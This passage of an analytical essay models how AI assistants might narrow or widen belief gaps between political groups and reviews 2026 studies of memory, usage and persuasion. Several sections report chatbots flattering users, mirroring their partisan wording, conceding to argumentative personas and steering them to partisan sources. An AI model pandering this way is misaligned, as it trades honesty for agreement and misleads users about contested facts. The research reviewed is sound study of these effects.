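Knowledge collapse is a wider term for a decline in what people themselves know or can easily find. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) takes the term from the researcher Andrew Peterson, who used it for a "progressive narrowing over time" of the available information. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar use it for a loss of general knowledge that occurs when people make less effort to learn. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to what everyone knows. If an AI model gives them good enough personal advice, they may stop making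 the effort, and this general knowledge can eventually vanish even though the advice remains good.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25 percent fall in public contributions to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as partial evidence for this process. But it argues that the model does not make collapse inevitable. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats each generation as identical people who never overlap with the next. She argues that adding older people who pass on what they know would change the model's main conclusions about stability.

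The aggregator model also assumes that people never change how much they rely on the assistant. In Le's model of people and AI, they do. Each person can find out a fact at some cost or ask the AI at almost no cost, and people move toward whichever option leaves them better off. If a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it out costs 0.3, people keep switching to the AI until its accuracy falls to 70 percent, because asking is then no better than finding out. On average, people end up no better off than before the AI existed, though when costs differ, those who find learning hardest still gain. Because people can change how much they rely on the AI, errors don't grow without limit, but this holds only if people can tell how accurate the AI is. Le has not tested the result with real users.

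Having several assistants would not necessarily break the feedback loop either. If everyone uses two assistants equally and both retrain at the same speed, they act as one assistant with the average of their training weights, much as two fixed sources act as one source. Using two helps only if their biases offset each other, which is unlikely if both learn mostly from the same majority. Acemoglu and colleagues leave competing assistants, and people who change how much they rely on an assistant, to later research.

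### What would weaken the feedback

The most direct remedy is to train assistants partly on evidence that does not come from their users' beliefs. For the water supply, that might mean laboratory tests of the wells. Suppose these tests are accurate and make up a tenth of what the assistant learns in each retraining. With β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, once the two groups agree, their remaining error halves about every 47 rounds. Their beliefs converge on the test results because those are the only input that never changes, so if the laboratory's equipment is faulty, the population will slowly converge on the faulty reading.

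Qiu and colleagues point to human fact-checking and to AI abilities that don't come from copying people as two forces that work against shared errors. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run a program to see if it works, so shared errors in mathematics and programming should be easier to correct than errors about history or politics, where much of the evidence is what other people have written.

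Users can also bring in outside evidence by checking answers. In Le's example, if checking has a cost of 0.05 and people look up the answer themselves whenever the AI model's answer fails the check, the model's accuracy settles at 93 percent instead of 70. What they write afterward is correct, so the next AI model learns from better text. The benefit depends on checking being much easier than finding the answer from scratch, so designers have a reason to link answers to sources that people can quickly verify.

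Keeping old training data and retraining slowly would both preserve evidence from before the loop began, but they would also make a model more likely to give outdated answers when the world changes. Le trained language models on text about where 2,000 fictional people lived. When 40 percent of them moved between generations and 30 percent of the training text was fresh, models that built on the previous generation's learning gave an outdated city for 21 percent of people. Models that learned only from fresh text did so for at most 3 percent. Slow retraining looks better in Acemoglu and colleagues' model partly because the truth there never changes.

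A summary from MIT describes a more drastic policy based on the model of declining effort. Governments would first suspend the use of AI agents while public knowledge recovers, then permanently cap how accurate the agents' advice can be. With such a cap, people might keep learning for themselves, but the training data would still overcount the majority. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also find that better ways of collecting and sharing what people have learned always make collapse less likely. An assistant could be one of those ways, provided its designers can separate what people found out for themselves from what it told them.

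## Whether different users hear the same answer

An assistant can be a common source only if people with different politics get roughly the same answers from it. Smith and Matthews think they do, while Brady and Finkel expect each side to hear its own views repeated. To find out, researchers have asked the same questions from many people's accounts, studied how answers change with a user's wording, and asked several assistants the same questions.

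### One set of questions, many accounts

Most audits of chatbots use a developer interface, which has no history with any particular user. For the November 2026 US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy instead audited ChatGPT through people's own accounts. They recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, a browser extension sent a set of election questions from each person's account and recorded the replies.

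The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. One was about how tariffs had affected the country. Another was about who to vote for in Texas, given that the user cared most about the cost of living. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers never told ChatGPT, which could only infer it from earlier conversations.

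Each account sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary by chance, and the repeats show how much. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale, where −3 was the most favorable to Democrats and +3 the most favorable to Republicans. Both models saw the four answers together in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

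With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. Regardless of direction, an answer with memory differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. Memory changed the slant of answers about news the most, which counts against some writers' expectation that assistants will give everyone the same account of events.

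The judges found that ChatGPT outright recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The Center for Information Technology Policy reported that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, but did not differ substantially in sources or tone. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasize.

Individual answers could change much more than the average. When a Democrat asked about the Michigan race and named protecting democracy as their main concern, the answer scored 0 without memory. With memory, it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. When a Republican in Ohio asked about prescription drug costs, the answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so personalization removed a slant toward the other party.

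Any constant bias in the AI judges should largely cancel out, because a judge that rates everything too far to the left does so whether memory is on or off. The sample is a greater limitation, since it covers only four days, one company's assistant, and people willing to install the extension. The researchers also warn that their results are preliminary and that the numbers may change as they refine the data and methods.

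### Why 0.10 is not κ

Mirroring (κ) compares the difference between the answers two groups hear with the difference between their beliefs, but the audit measured only the answers. The audit's standard deviations measure how much ratings vary among answers, not how much opinions vary among people, so a shift of 0.10 standard deviations does not mean that κ is 0.1.

We can roughly estimate the κ that comes from memory if we assume how far apart Democrats' and Republicans' own views are. If 0.12 standard deviations is about 0.1 points on the judges' scale, then 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points, and memory moves the answers the two groups hear about 0.17 points apart. If a typical Democrat's views would score −1 and a typical Republican's +1, κ is 0.17/2, or about 0.08. It would be 0.17 if their views were one point apart and 0.04 if they were four points apart.

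In the segregated example with h = 9, an assistant widens the gap only if κ is above 0.8. For memory alone to reach that level, typical Democrats and Republicans would have to be 0.2 points apart on a seven-point scale, which is hard to believe. Allowing for sampling error doesn't make it plausible either. The shift of 0.10 is statistically significant, so its margin of error is smaller than the estimate, and the true value is unlikely to be much above 0.20.

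However, this conversion covers only what memory adds. ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off, so the answers without memory may have been slightly personalized too. All the participants also sent questions written by political scientists. In ordinary use, Democrats and Republicans choose and word their own questions, which gives an assistant another way to infer their views.

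### Leading questions and long arguments

Chatbots have adapted to users' politics since the early days of ChatGPT. Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation before asking it about public figures and organizations. When told the user was left-leaning, it tended to make more positive statements about those on the left. An MIT study of 16 million answers from the 2024 election concluded that models "can be sensitive to steering" (reported in Fortune, 2025). Those models are now old, but newer work has looked more closely at how the adaptation happens.

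In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) measured how ChatGPT's wording varied with the user's in WildChat, the collection of conversations that Qiu and colleagues searched for signs of lock-in. They listed 60 pairs of terms that conservatives and liberals use for the same thing, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". They scored each user's messages and ChatGPT's replies from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms), excluding conversations in which the user asked for a particular slant. Across 7,674 conversations, a one-point increase in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point increase in ChatGPT's.

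This figure comes closer to measuring κ than the Princeton result does, because it shows how far an answer moves as the user's position moves, with both on the same scale. But it is based on the answer's vocabulary rather than the opinions it expresses. If a user asks whether many illegal immigrants vote and ChatGPT replies that very few illegal immigrants vote, the reply counts as conservative because it uses the phrase "illegal immigrants", even though it contradicts a claim popular with conservatives.

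When the same person used different terms in different conversations, the figure rose to 0.42. ChatGPT's answers therefore seem to have depended more on the user's current wording than on any settled impression of the user. If so, two groups that word their questions differently can get different answers even from an assistant that has no information about them.

The main experiment in *AI Pandering*, by Bisbee and colleagues, used simulated users. A DeepSeek model played five personas with politics ranging from far left to far right, each in friendly, curious and confrontational versions. The personas argued with ChatGPT-4o and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines, making their views plain and trying to persuade the chatbot without ever naming their ideology. The chatbots moved toward endorsing the persona's original view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations.

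Their answers to factual questions asked after the argument varied less. ChatGPT flatly denied that many illegal immigrants had voted in 2020 in about 60 to 70 percent of conversations with the most conservative persona, compared with over 85 percent for centrists and liberals. Many of the other answers acknowledged "concerns" before noting that investigations had found no evidence. ChatGPT told nearly everyone that vaccines do not do more harm than good. Politics also made no visible difference to its explanation of global warming.

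κ therefore depends on the subject. It seems to be near zero where the evidence is strong and a wrong answer would embarrass the company, and higher where an assistant can hedge without saying anything false. The water dispute could fall on either side of that line. An assistant would probably report a clear laboratory result to both communities in the same way, but it might change its tone if they asked whether officials could be trusted.

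The chatbots also recommended different sources to different users. The two conservative personas received 95 percent of Grok's recommendations of right-wing news outlets, and the two liberal ones received 81 percent of its recommendations of left-wing outlets. Grok suggested conservative authors to the most conservative persona over 90 percent of the time and to the most liberal less than 4 percent of the time. An assistant could therefore give both groups the same facts and still widen the gap between their beliefs by recommending different sources. That effect would not show up in κ, because the recommendations change what people hear from other sources.

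Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit, since the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. The simulated users also judged when they had won an argument, and may have done so too readily. Newer models may differ from ChatGPT-4o. According to MediaPost, OpenAI found about 30 percent less political bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses to a sample of real requests showed signs of political bias, but most requests have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence about responses to political ones.

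As an argument went on, the chatbot's wording became slightly more like the persona's, rising by 0.0016 per turn on a similarity measure that typically stood between 0.7 and 0.8. Most of this change came from arguments with the far-right persona, whose wording started furthest from the chatbot's. The chatbots apparently adapt early and change only a little afterward, though an argument of a few rounds is weak evidence about months of daily use.

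CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes two studies that come closer to regular use. In one, researchers at MIT and Penn State compared chatbots with and without memory for 38 people and found that memory increased "perspective sycophancy", in which a chatbot presents things from the user's political viewpoint. In the other, researchers examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96 percent of them without being asked. People who talk to ChatGPT every day may therefore build a detailed profile without meaning to.

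### Flatterers and friends

An assistant can widen the gap only if it agrees with people more than their friends do, so measuring assistants alone cannot settle the question. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human respondents did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. But these were questions about personal conduct, and the human answers didn't come from the user's own like-minded friends, who may take the user's side when a stranger would not.

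In experiments on political flattery, according to Tech Policy Press, Rathje and colleagues asked people how strongly they supported gun control, for example, and how certain they were, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot. The researchers had told some of the chatbots to validate the user. The increases in extremity and certainty reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* therefore show what a high κ does to people, but not how high κ is in an assistant that nobody has told to flatter.

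### Echoing in online comments

People also use assistants to write to each other, which can change what their contacts hear. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022 with the three months after, and used the same months a year earlier to allow for seasonal changes. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by how often it used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" or "gas prices".

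After the launch, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved about 0.003 to the left and comments by conservative-leaning authors about 0.003 to the right. A shift of that size would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side, because most comments are very close to zero on this scale. The shift was concentrated among people who rarely commented, whose writing also became longer and more like a chatbot's. Comments grew slightly less hostile and toxic over the same period.

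Wang and colleagues trace the shift to replies. Comments that appeared to be AI-assisted moved toward the view in the post they answered, whichever side it came from. They reinforced posts from the commenter's own side and were more moderate than usual in reply to the other side, but the first effect was much stronger. ChatGPT seems to have adapted its replies to the view in the post rather than to the user's own view.

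Echoing alone does not fully explain the result. A reply that moves part of the way toward a post falls between the author's usual position and the post's. A reply can be more extreme than the author's usual comments only if the post was more extreme than those comments, or if ChatGPT went further than the post.

The method for detecting AI-assisted comments is also questionable. Wang and colleagues labeled the 30 percent of comments with the lowest "human probability" as AI-assisted. The average comment had a human probability of only 28.6 percent, yet three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed, so the software must have given low scores to many comments that people wrote alone. Wang and colleagues argue that such errors average out over millions of comments. That is reasonable if the errors are random, but not if the software tends to misclassify a particular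 style of political writing as AI-assisted.

The study is better evidence of a change in public argument than of a change in beliefs. Wang and colleagues also make this distinction, since a liberal who posts more liberal comments has not necessarily become more liberal. But more partisan comments could still slow the narrowing of the gap among their readers.

### Differences between assistants

Even if each assistant gave all its users the same answer, users of different assistants could still hear different answers. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, asked five leading models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the midterms. They collected over 15,750 answers and recorded what the models searched for, found and cited. When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually shared less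 than 10 percent of their sources.

The models searched for different information about the election. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 percent, while GPT and Gemini searched mostly for positions and rarely for polls. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations were to news. The most-used outlet was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok.

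These differences weaken The Argument's case that overlapping training data makes the leading models much alike, because for current events the models also rely on what they find on the web that day. Models that cite different websites may still give the same answer, though. Yahoo republishes stories from other outlets, so two models can cite separate sites for the same report. If the sources are independent, an error in one is less likely to mislead the users of every assistant.

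Models disagree far more when they are forced to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a TechCrunch report on a test by the research studio Convovo, which told Grok and GPT to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to hedge. Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent, and they agreed less than 10 percent of the time. Local politics made little difference to GPT, which chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

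A forced choice shows which party a model prefers but not how strongly. A model at +0.1 and another at −0.1 could name different parties in every race, so the test doesn't show that Grok and GPT are at opposite ends of the scale. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit supports this objection, since ChatGPT rarely recommended anyone in it.

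The models differ less in tests that let them answer more freely. Digital Trends describes a *Washington Post* comparison in which Grok gave more right-leaning responses than the other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets around Christian and conservative values, also frequently gave left-leaning answers. These results are consistent with Burn-Murdoch's test, in which Grok had a moderating effect on hardline conservatives.

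AI assistants differ more on particular factual claims than these broad political positions suggest. Grok and Perplexity agreed only about half the time in Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), the study of fact-checking on X that Smith cites.

### Who chooses which assistant

Such differences can divide groups only if the groups prefer different assistants. There is little direct evidence on this, and the best comes from the same study. People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. Both services were available on X, so the makeup of X's users cannot explain the difference. But fact-checks made up only 7.6 percent of requests to the two services, and someone who uses Grok in a public argument may use ChatGPT for everything else.

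Renault and colleagues also showed fact-checks to 1,592 Americans in an experiment. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to verdicts they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. An assistant's political reputation may therefore affect how much weight people give its answers, as well as whether they use it.

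Partial sorting has a smaller effect than complete sorting. Suppose that 70 percent of conservatives and 30 percent of liberals use an assistant whose answer is at +0.2, and everyone else uses one whose answer is at −0.2. The average answer is then +0.08 for conservatives and −0.08 for liberals, a difference of 0.16, compared with 0.4 under complete sorting. With h = 9, β = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and a starting gap of 2, the lasting gap is 0.95, about halfway between 0.91 for one shared assistant and 1.00 for complete sorting.

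Users may not need to switch products to get answers that match their views. CJR quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT should start from a middle position but let users move it a long way from there. He said that if someone wants a conservative assistant, "it should reflect you." People who used such a setting would be choosing a high κ.

### How large mirroring is likely to be

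The table converts the main findings into rough values of κ and shows the lasting gap each would produce with the same weights, assuming the assistant's weight comes evenly from people's other conversations. Without an assistant, the gap would be 1.11. The last row counts every conversation in which the chatbot moved toward the persona's view as complete agreement, which favors the pessimists' case.

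| Kind of use | Rough κ | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions, with memory on | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Questions in the user's own political vocabulary | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| Arguments with a determined partisan | 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.05 to 1.14 |

For ordinary questions, these values are well below the threshold of 0.8. A κ of 0.32 would widen the gap only if h were below about 2, in a population where people already mixed fairly freely. Even if arguments had a κ of 0.9 and all other use a κ of 0.32, arguments would have to make up more than 80 percent of political use to raise the average above 0.8.

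That average could hide a minority of users whose assistants agree with them much more than most do. People who argue about politics with a chatbot every day have longer histories, ask more leading questions and probably talk more about politics with their friends. There is little evidence about these users, because the Princeton audit used standard questions, the WildChat conversations were mostly brief, and the determined partisans in Bisbee and colleagues' work were simulated. An audit that followed heavy users for several months and recorded the questions they asked would give a much better estimate of κ for this group, where it is likely to be highest.

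## How much people rely on assistants and what that replaces

An assistant can change the gap between two groups' beliefs only if people give its answers some weight. In most of the examples so far, this weight, β, is 0.1. Whether that is realistic depends on how many people ask assistants about disputed matters and how much the answers change their beliefs.

### How many people ask

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 49 percent of American adults used chatbots and 24 percent used them every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Many users consult the same product, since 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT. Most chatbot use has little to do with politics. A fifth of adults asked chatbots for medical advice, but only 13 percent used them to get news. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center linked to the Associated Press, found lower daily use of 11 percent,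 up from 6 percent in 2024.

Estimates of how many Americans ask AI about elections range from 8 to 40 percent. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the 8 percent figure, from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai) gives 15 percent, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives 21 percent, from an AP-NORC poll. The Center for Information Technology Policy cites the 40 percent figure, which comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

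| Survey | Whom it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2026 | Adults using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Change Research, May 2026 | Registered voters who plan to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Adults who have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| National Conference on Citizenship and Carter Center | Adults who have used AI for election-related information | 40% |

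Differences in the questions probably explain much of this range. Pew counted people who were using chatbots for this purpose at the time. AP-NORC also counted people who only planned to, and it asked about AI in general, which some respondents may take to include AI summaries in search results. A question about any past use of AI for anything related to elections would produce an even higher figure.

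The share of people who say they get news from chatbots depends on how the question is worded, even when the same organization asks. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports a 2025 survey in which 25 percent of adults got news from chatbots at least rarely. When Pew asked a yes-or-no question in February 2026, only 13 percent said they used chatbots to get news, although chatbot use had been rising. People who rarely get news this way probably answer no.

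British figures vary in the same way. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people just after the 2024 general election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They found that 32 percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs before the vote. But in the same survey's comparison of sources of political information, chatbots stood at 9 percent, against 54 percent for television and 36 percent for social media.

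For the model, what people ask matters as much as how many of them ask. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that in Pew's October survey, 71 percent of those who used chatbots for election information checked claims they had heard elsewhere, and 40 percent wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate. The second group is only about 3 percent of all adults. AP-NORC asked a broader question, about using AI to decide whom to vote for, and got 10 percent.

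### From a change of opinion to a weight

An experiment can measure reliance by comparing how far people move with how far they could have moved. Suppose someone rates a policy at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the assistant's answer is at 20. After the conversation, the person is at 56. They have moved 4 points out of a possible 40, so

β = (60 − 56)/(60 − 20) = 0.1

The weight depends on the assistant's position as well as the size of the shift. If the assistant had argued for a position of 0, the same 4-point shift would mean a weight of only 0.07. The experiment also needs a comparison group, because some people change their answers when they see the same question twice.

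The large persuasion experiments of 2025 could have found large shifts in belief even if the same people would hardly move in everyday use. The Center for Information Technology Policy cites work by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* as evidence that conversations with chatbots can sway voters. In the *Science* study that Burn-Murdoch used to justify his 20 percent weighting, researchers told the models to persuade people. A model arguing for one side takes a position near the end of the scale, whereas an ordinary answer is usually closer to the middle. If people move a tenth of the way toward the assistant's position (β = 0.1), a person at 60 moves 6 points toward an advocate at 0 but only 1 point toward a balanced answer at 50.

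Luettgau and colleagues' trials are closer to everyday use. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the others used a search engine. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after doing the research.

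Researching a topic made people's beliefs more accurate, by nearly the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. The gain was 0.26, and the estimated difference between the two tools was 0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.09 to 0.13. The result held for each of the three kinds of chatbot. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes to research both topics, compared with 20 for search engine users.

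These figures allow a rough estimate of β. On average, participants rated true statements about one point higher than false ones. Research increased that difference by about 40 percent, or roughly 0.4 points. A chatbot that fully endorsed every true statement and fully rejected every false one would rate them six points apart, five more than the participants did. Participants moved 0.4 of those five points, which gives a weight of 0.08. If the chatbot hedged and rated them four points apart, the weight would be 0.4/3, or 0.13.

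A β of 0.1 is therefore reasonable for one research session of about nine minutes. But the estimate depends on an assumed position for the chatbot, which the trials did not measure, and it averages over people who may have moved by very different amounts.

In a follow-up with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support participants' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed the gain in accuracy. The gain should have shrunk if participants had simply followed a chatbot that argued for the wrong side half the time. The instructions therefore seem to have had little influence on participants' factual beliefs.

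This result is more reassuring about facts than about extremity, because Luettgau and colleagues counted a change in extremism only when someone crossed the midpoint of the scale. They would not have counted a person who went from mildly to strongly favoring tighter immigration rules. That may be one reason Rathje and colleagues found that agreeing chatbots made attitudes more extreme and the trials did not.

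Ordinary users probably rely on a single answer less than these participants did. The trials recruited people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and gave them topics to investigate. Someone at home may read two lines of an answer and move on. The trials also measured beliefs right after the research, before participants had time to talk to friends or forget.

Repeated use works in the other direction. Suppose each consultation moves a person a tenth of the remaining distance to the assistant's position, and a share r of the total movement survives until the next one. The movement levels off at

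0.1/(1 − 0.9r)

of the original distance. If 40 percent survives each time, regular use moves the person 16 percent of the way. If 80 percent survives, the figure is 36 percent, and if nothing fades, the person eventually reaches the assistant's position. One conversation tells us little about which of these is closer to the truth, although the month-long effect of Walter's depolarizing chatbot suggests that some changes fade slowly.

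### The case that the effect will be small

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science paper, predicts that fears about AI and public opinion will "outstrip reality". It argues that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news even if they use AI constantly, and that durably changing opinion across a whole population is difficult. On this view, AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to transform how they understand politics. The paper predicts larger effects elsewhere, such as in what AI allows groups with few resources to produce.

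People's current habits support this argument. In the 2025 Pew survey, 75 percent of Americans never got news from chatbots and fewer than 1 percent preferred them to other sources. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* describes a Pew poll in which only 1 percent said they turn to a chatbot first when news breaks. Among Change Research's respondents, 68 percent relied on news articles to learn about candidates, far more than relied on chatbots.

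The average β is the share of people who consult an assistant multiplied by the average weight they give it. If 8 percent of people consult one and each gives it a weight of 0.1, the average β is only 0.008. The next table applies this to the segregated groups from earlier, with h = 9, γ = 0.2 and a starting gap of 2. It assumes that users are spread evenly through both groups, that other people listen to them as much as to anyone else, and that the assistant gives everyone the same answer.

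| Share of people who use the assistant | Average β | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.11 |
| 8% | 0.008 | 1.09 |
| 21% | 0.021 | 1.06 |
| 40% | 0.040 | 1.02 |
| Everyone | 0.100 | 0.91 |

At Pew's level of use, the assistant narrows the gap by less than 2 percent. Even at 40 percent, it narrows it by about 8 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because they are based on users consulting the assistant as often as they exchange opinions with other people. Someone who discusses politics every week but asks a chatbot about it once before an election gives the chatbot much less weight. The widening that pessimists predict would also be small if hardly anyone consulted the assistant about politics.

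However, election questions are only a small part of what people ask. A survey about candidates might not cover the dispute over the water supply, but residents could ask a chatbot whether their water is safe, just as many people already ask for medical advice. Beliefs about health, crime or the economy can later affect how people vote, even if nobody thought of the question as political.

Surveys of chatbot use also miss people who get AI answers without choosing to consult an assistant. In the February Pew survey, 60 percent of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. If all of them gave these summaries a weight of 0.1, the average β would be 0.06 and the gap would settle at 0.98. A short summary probably influences people less than a nine-minute research session does.

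Use is growing too. The share of American adults who have used ChatGPT rose from 34 percent in early 2025 to 44 percent in early 2026, although Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In Britain, the newsletter anchorchange reports that one in five adults used a chatbot or an AI search service to find information about the 2026 elections. That is more than the 13 percent of eligible voters who used chatbots in 2024, but the newer figure also counts AI search.

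How long people's starting opinions last may matter more than any of this. With β = 0.008, the assistant barely moves people whose anchors stay fixed. But if each discussion resets their anchors, with γ = 0.2, the distance between the population's midpoint and the assistant's position would halve after about 18 full discussions. The small-effects view is therefore convincing for a single election campaign but less certain over a decade, although new events and other sources would also change people's beliefs in that time.

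### What people give up when they ask

An assistant also takes time and attention from something else. In the earlier calculations, it narrowed the gap when it replaced talk with like-minded friends and widened it when it replaced enough talk with the other group. It might mostly replace neither, because for breaking news, at least, it competes mainly with news organizations, search engines and social media. In the poll that Mediaite describes, 36 percent of Americans turned first to a preferred news organization for breaking news, 28 percent to a search engine, 19 percent to social media and only 5 percent to family, friends or acquaintances.

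Replacing a news source with an assistant can narrow or widen the gap, depending on who used that source. Suppose each group gives a weight of 0.1 to its own partisan outlet, whose position is fixed at +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The lasting gap is 1.36, the same as with two rival assistants. If both groups replace these outlets with one assistant that gives everyone the same answer, the gap falls to 0.91. If the same assistant instead replaces a local newspaper that both groups read, the gap stays at 0.91. If the assistant adapts to users as much as ChatGPT's vocabulary did in Bisbee and colleagues' data (κ = 0.32), replacing the newspaper widens the gap to 0.98.

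Kotran expects people to use chatbots instead of scrolling through a social media feed, which would be closer to replacing the partisan outlets. That is plausible for someone who would otherwise look for an answer on X, but people also scroll without a particular question in mind, and a chatbot doesn't obviously replace that habit.

Assistants are more likely to replace search, because a chatbot and a search engine can answer the same question. Luettgau and colleagues' results suggest that switching would make little difference to the accuracy of people's beliefs. They also found no sign that switching would change people's politics. Doing research made participants somewhat more favorable to progressive statements relative to conservative ones, but by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine.

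AI summaries make this comparison harder to apply now. Luettgau and colleagues note that most search engines have since added AI features, and that the chatbots they studied could not search the web, though newer ones usually can. Someone who reads only the summary gets a model's account instead of choosing among the links. This makes what conservatives and liberals read more alike if they would otherwise have opened different websites. But if they would all have opened the same source, such as the county's water report, they now read a model's paraphrase of it instead.

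Some people who use an assistant would otherwise have read nothing. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that critics of AI voting help should consider "what is the alternative", since most voters won't spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. In the model, an assistant that replaces a person's first impression takes weight from their starting opinion, which narrows the gap more than any other replacement. The assistant could therefore matter more for people who pay little attention to politics than their limited interest suggests.

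When someone asks a chatbot whether a friend's claim is true and believes the answer, the chatbot replaces some of the friend's influence. Most claims people hear come from their own group, so checking claims at random would mostly reduce the influence of like-minded friends. People may be more suspicious of the other side, but at h = 9, checking would widen the gap only if they checked the other side's claims at more than nine times the rate of their own side's. The surveys do not record whose claims people check.

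### When assistants write the conversation

Assistants can also change conversations without replacing them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) recruited 557 people for 60 online sessions about controversial political topics. In each of four rounds, participants talked in groups of two to four for three minutes, then chose whether to stay, join another group or start a new one.

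In a third of the sessions, people wrote everything themselves. In another third, GPT-4o suggested messages to help each person express their own view, which Huq and colleagues call individual assistance. In the rest, the suggestions also took account of other group members' views and were meant to build mutual understanding, which they call relational assistance. Participants could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

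People relied heavily on the suggestions. GPT-4o wrote 45 percent of the messages under individual assistance and 37 percent under relational assistance, and people sent 96 percent of the suggestions they used unedited. The assistant replaced some of people's own writing, as the number of messages they wrote themselves fell by about 24 percent in both cases, but the total number of messages rose.

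Participants changed whom they talked to but rarely changed their minds, updating their stance in only 6.4 percent of cases. Huq and colleagues measured how strongly people clustered with others who shared their views, on a scale from −1 to 1. Clustering fell by 0.135 with relational assistance and stayed the same or rose slightly without assistance. Relational suggestions made messages more positive, and people who sent many positive messages tended to end up in more politically mixed groups.

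Individual assistance did not significantly change that measure of clustering. But the groups' average views moved further apart than without assistance, as people with similar opinions gathered. An assistant that helps people say what they already think could therefore separate groups without changing anyone's opinion.

For two groups of equal size, this measure of clustering equals the segregation index, λ. If relational assistance lowered λ by 0.135 in the standard example, from 0.8 to 0.665, h would fall from 9 to about 5 and the lasting gap from 1.11 to 0.85. This would narrow the gap more than a common source does at β = 0.1, even though nobody in this calculation takes any opinion from the assistant.

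Lasting friendships probably change less easily than a chat group of strangers. The sessions also started from randomly assigned groups, so the experiment did not test whether an assistant can bring people together once they are highly segregated. Still, it points to an influence that surveys of chatbot use leave out. Someone who receives a message from a friend may take it as seriously as anything else the friend says, without knowing that an assistant wrote it. People who used more suggestions also sent more messages, so they took up a larger share of the conversation.

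## Whether people move toward a source they disagree with

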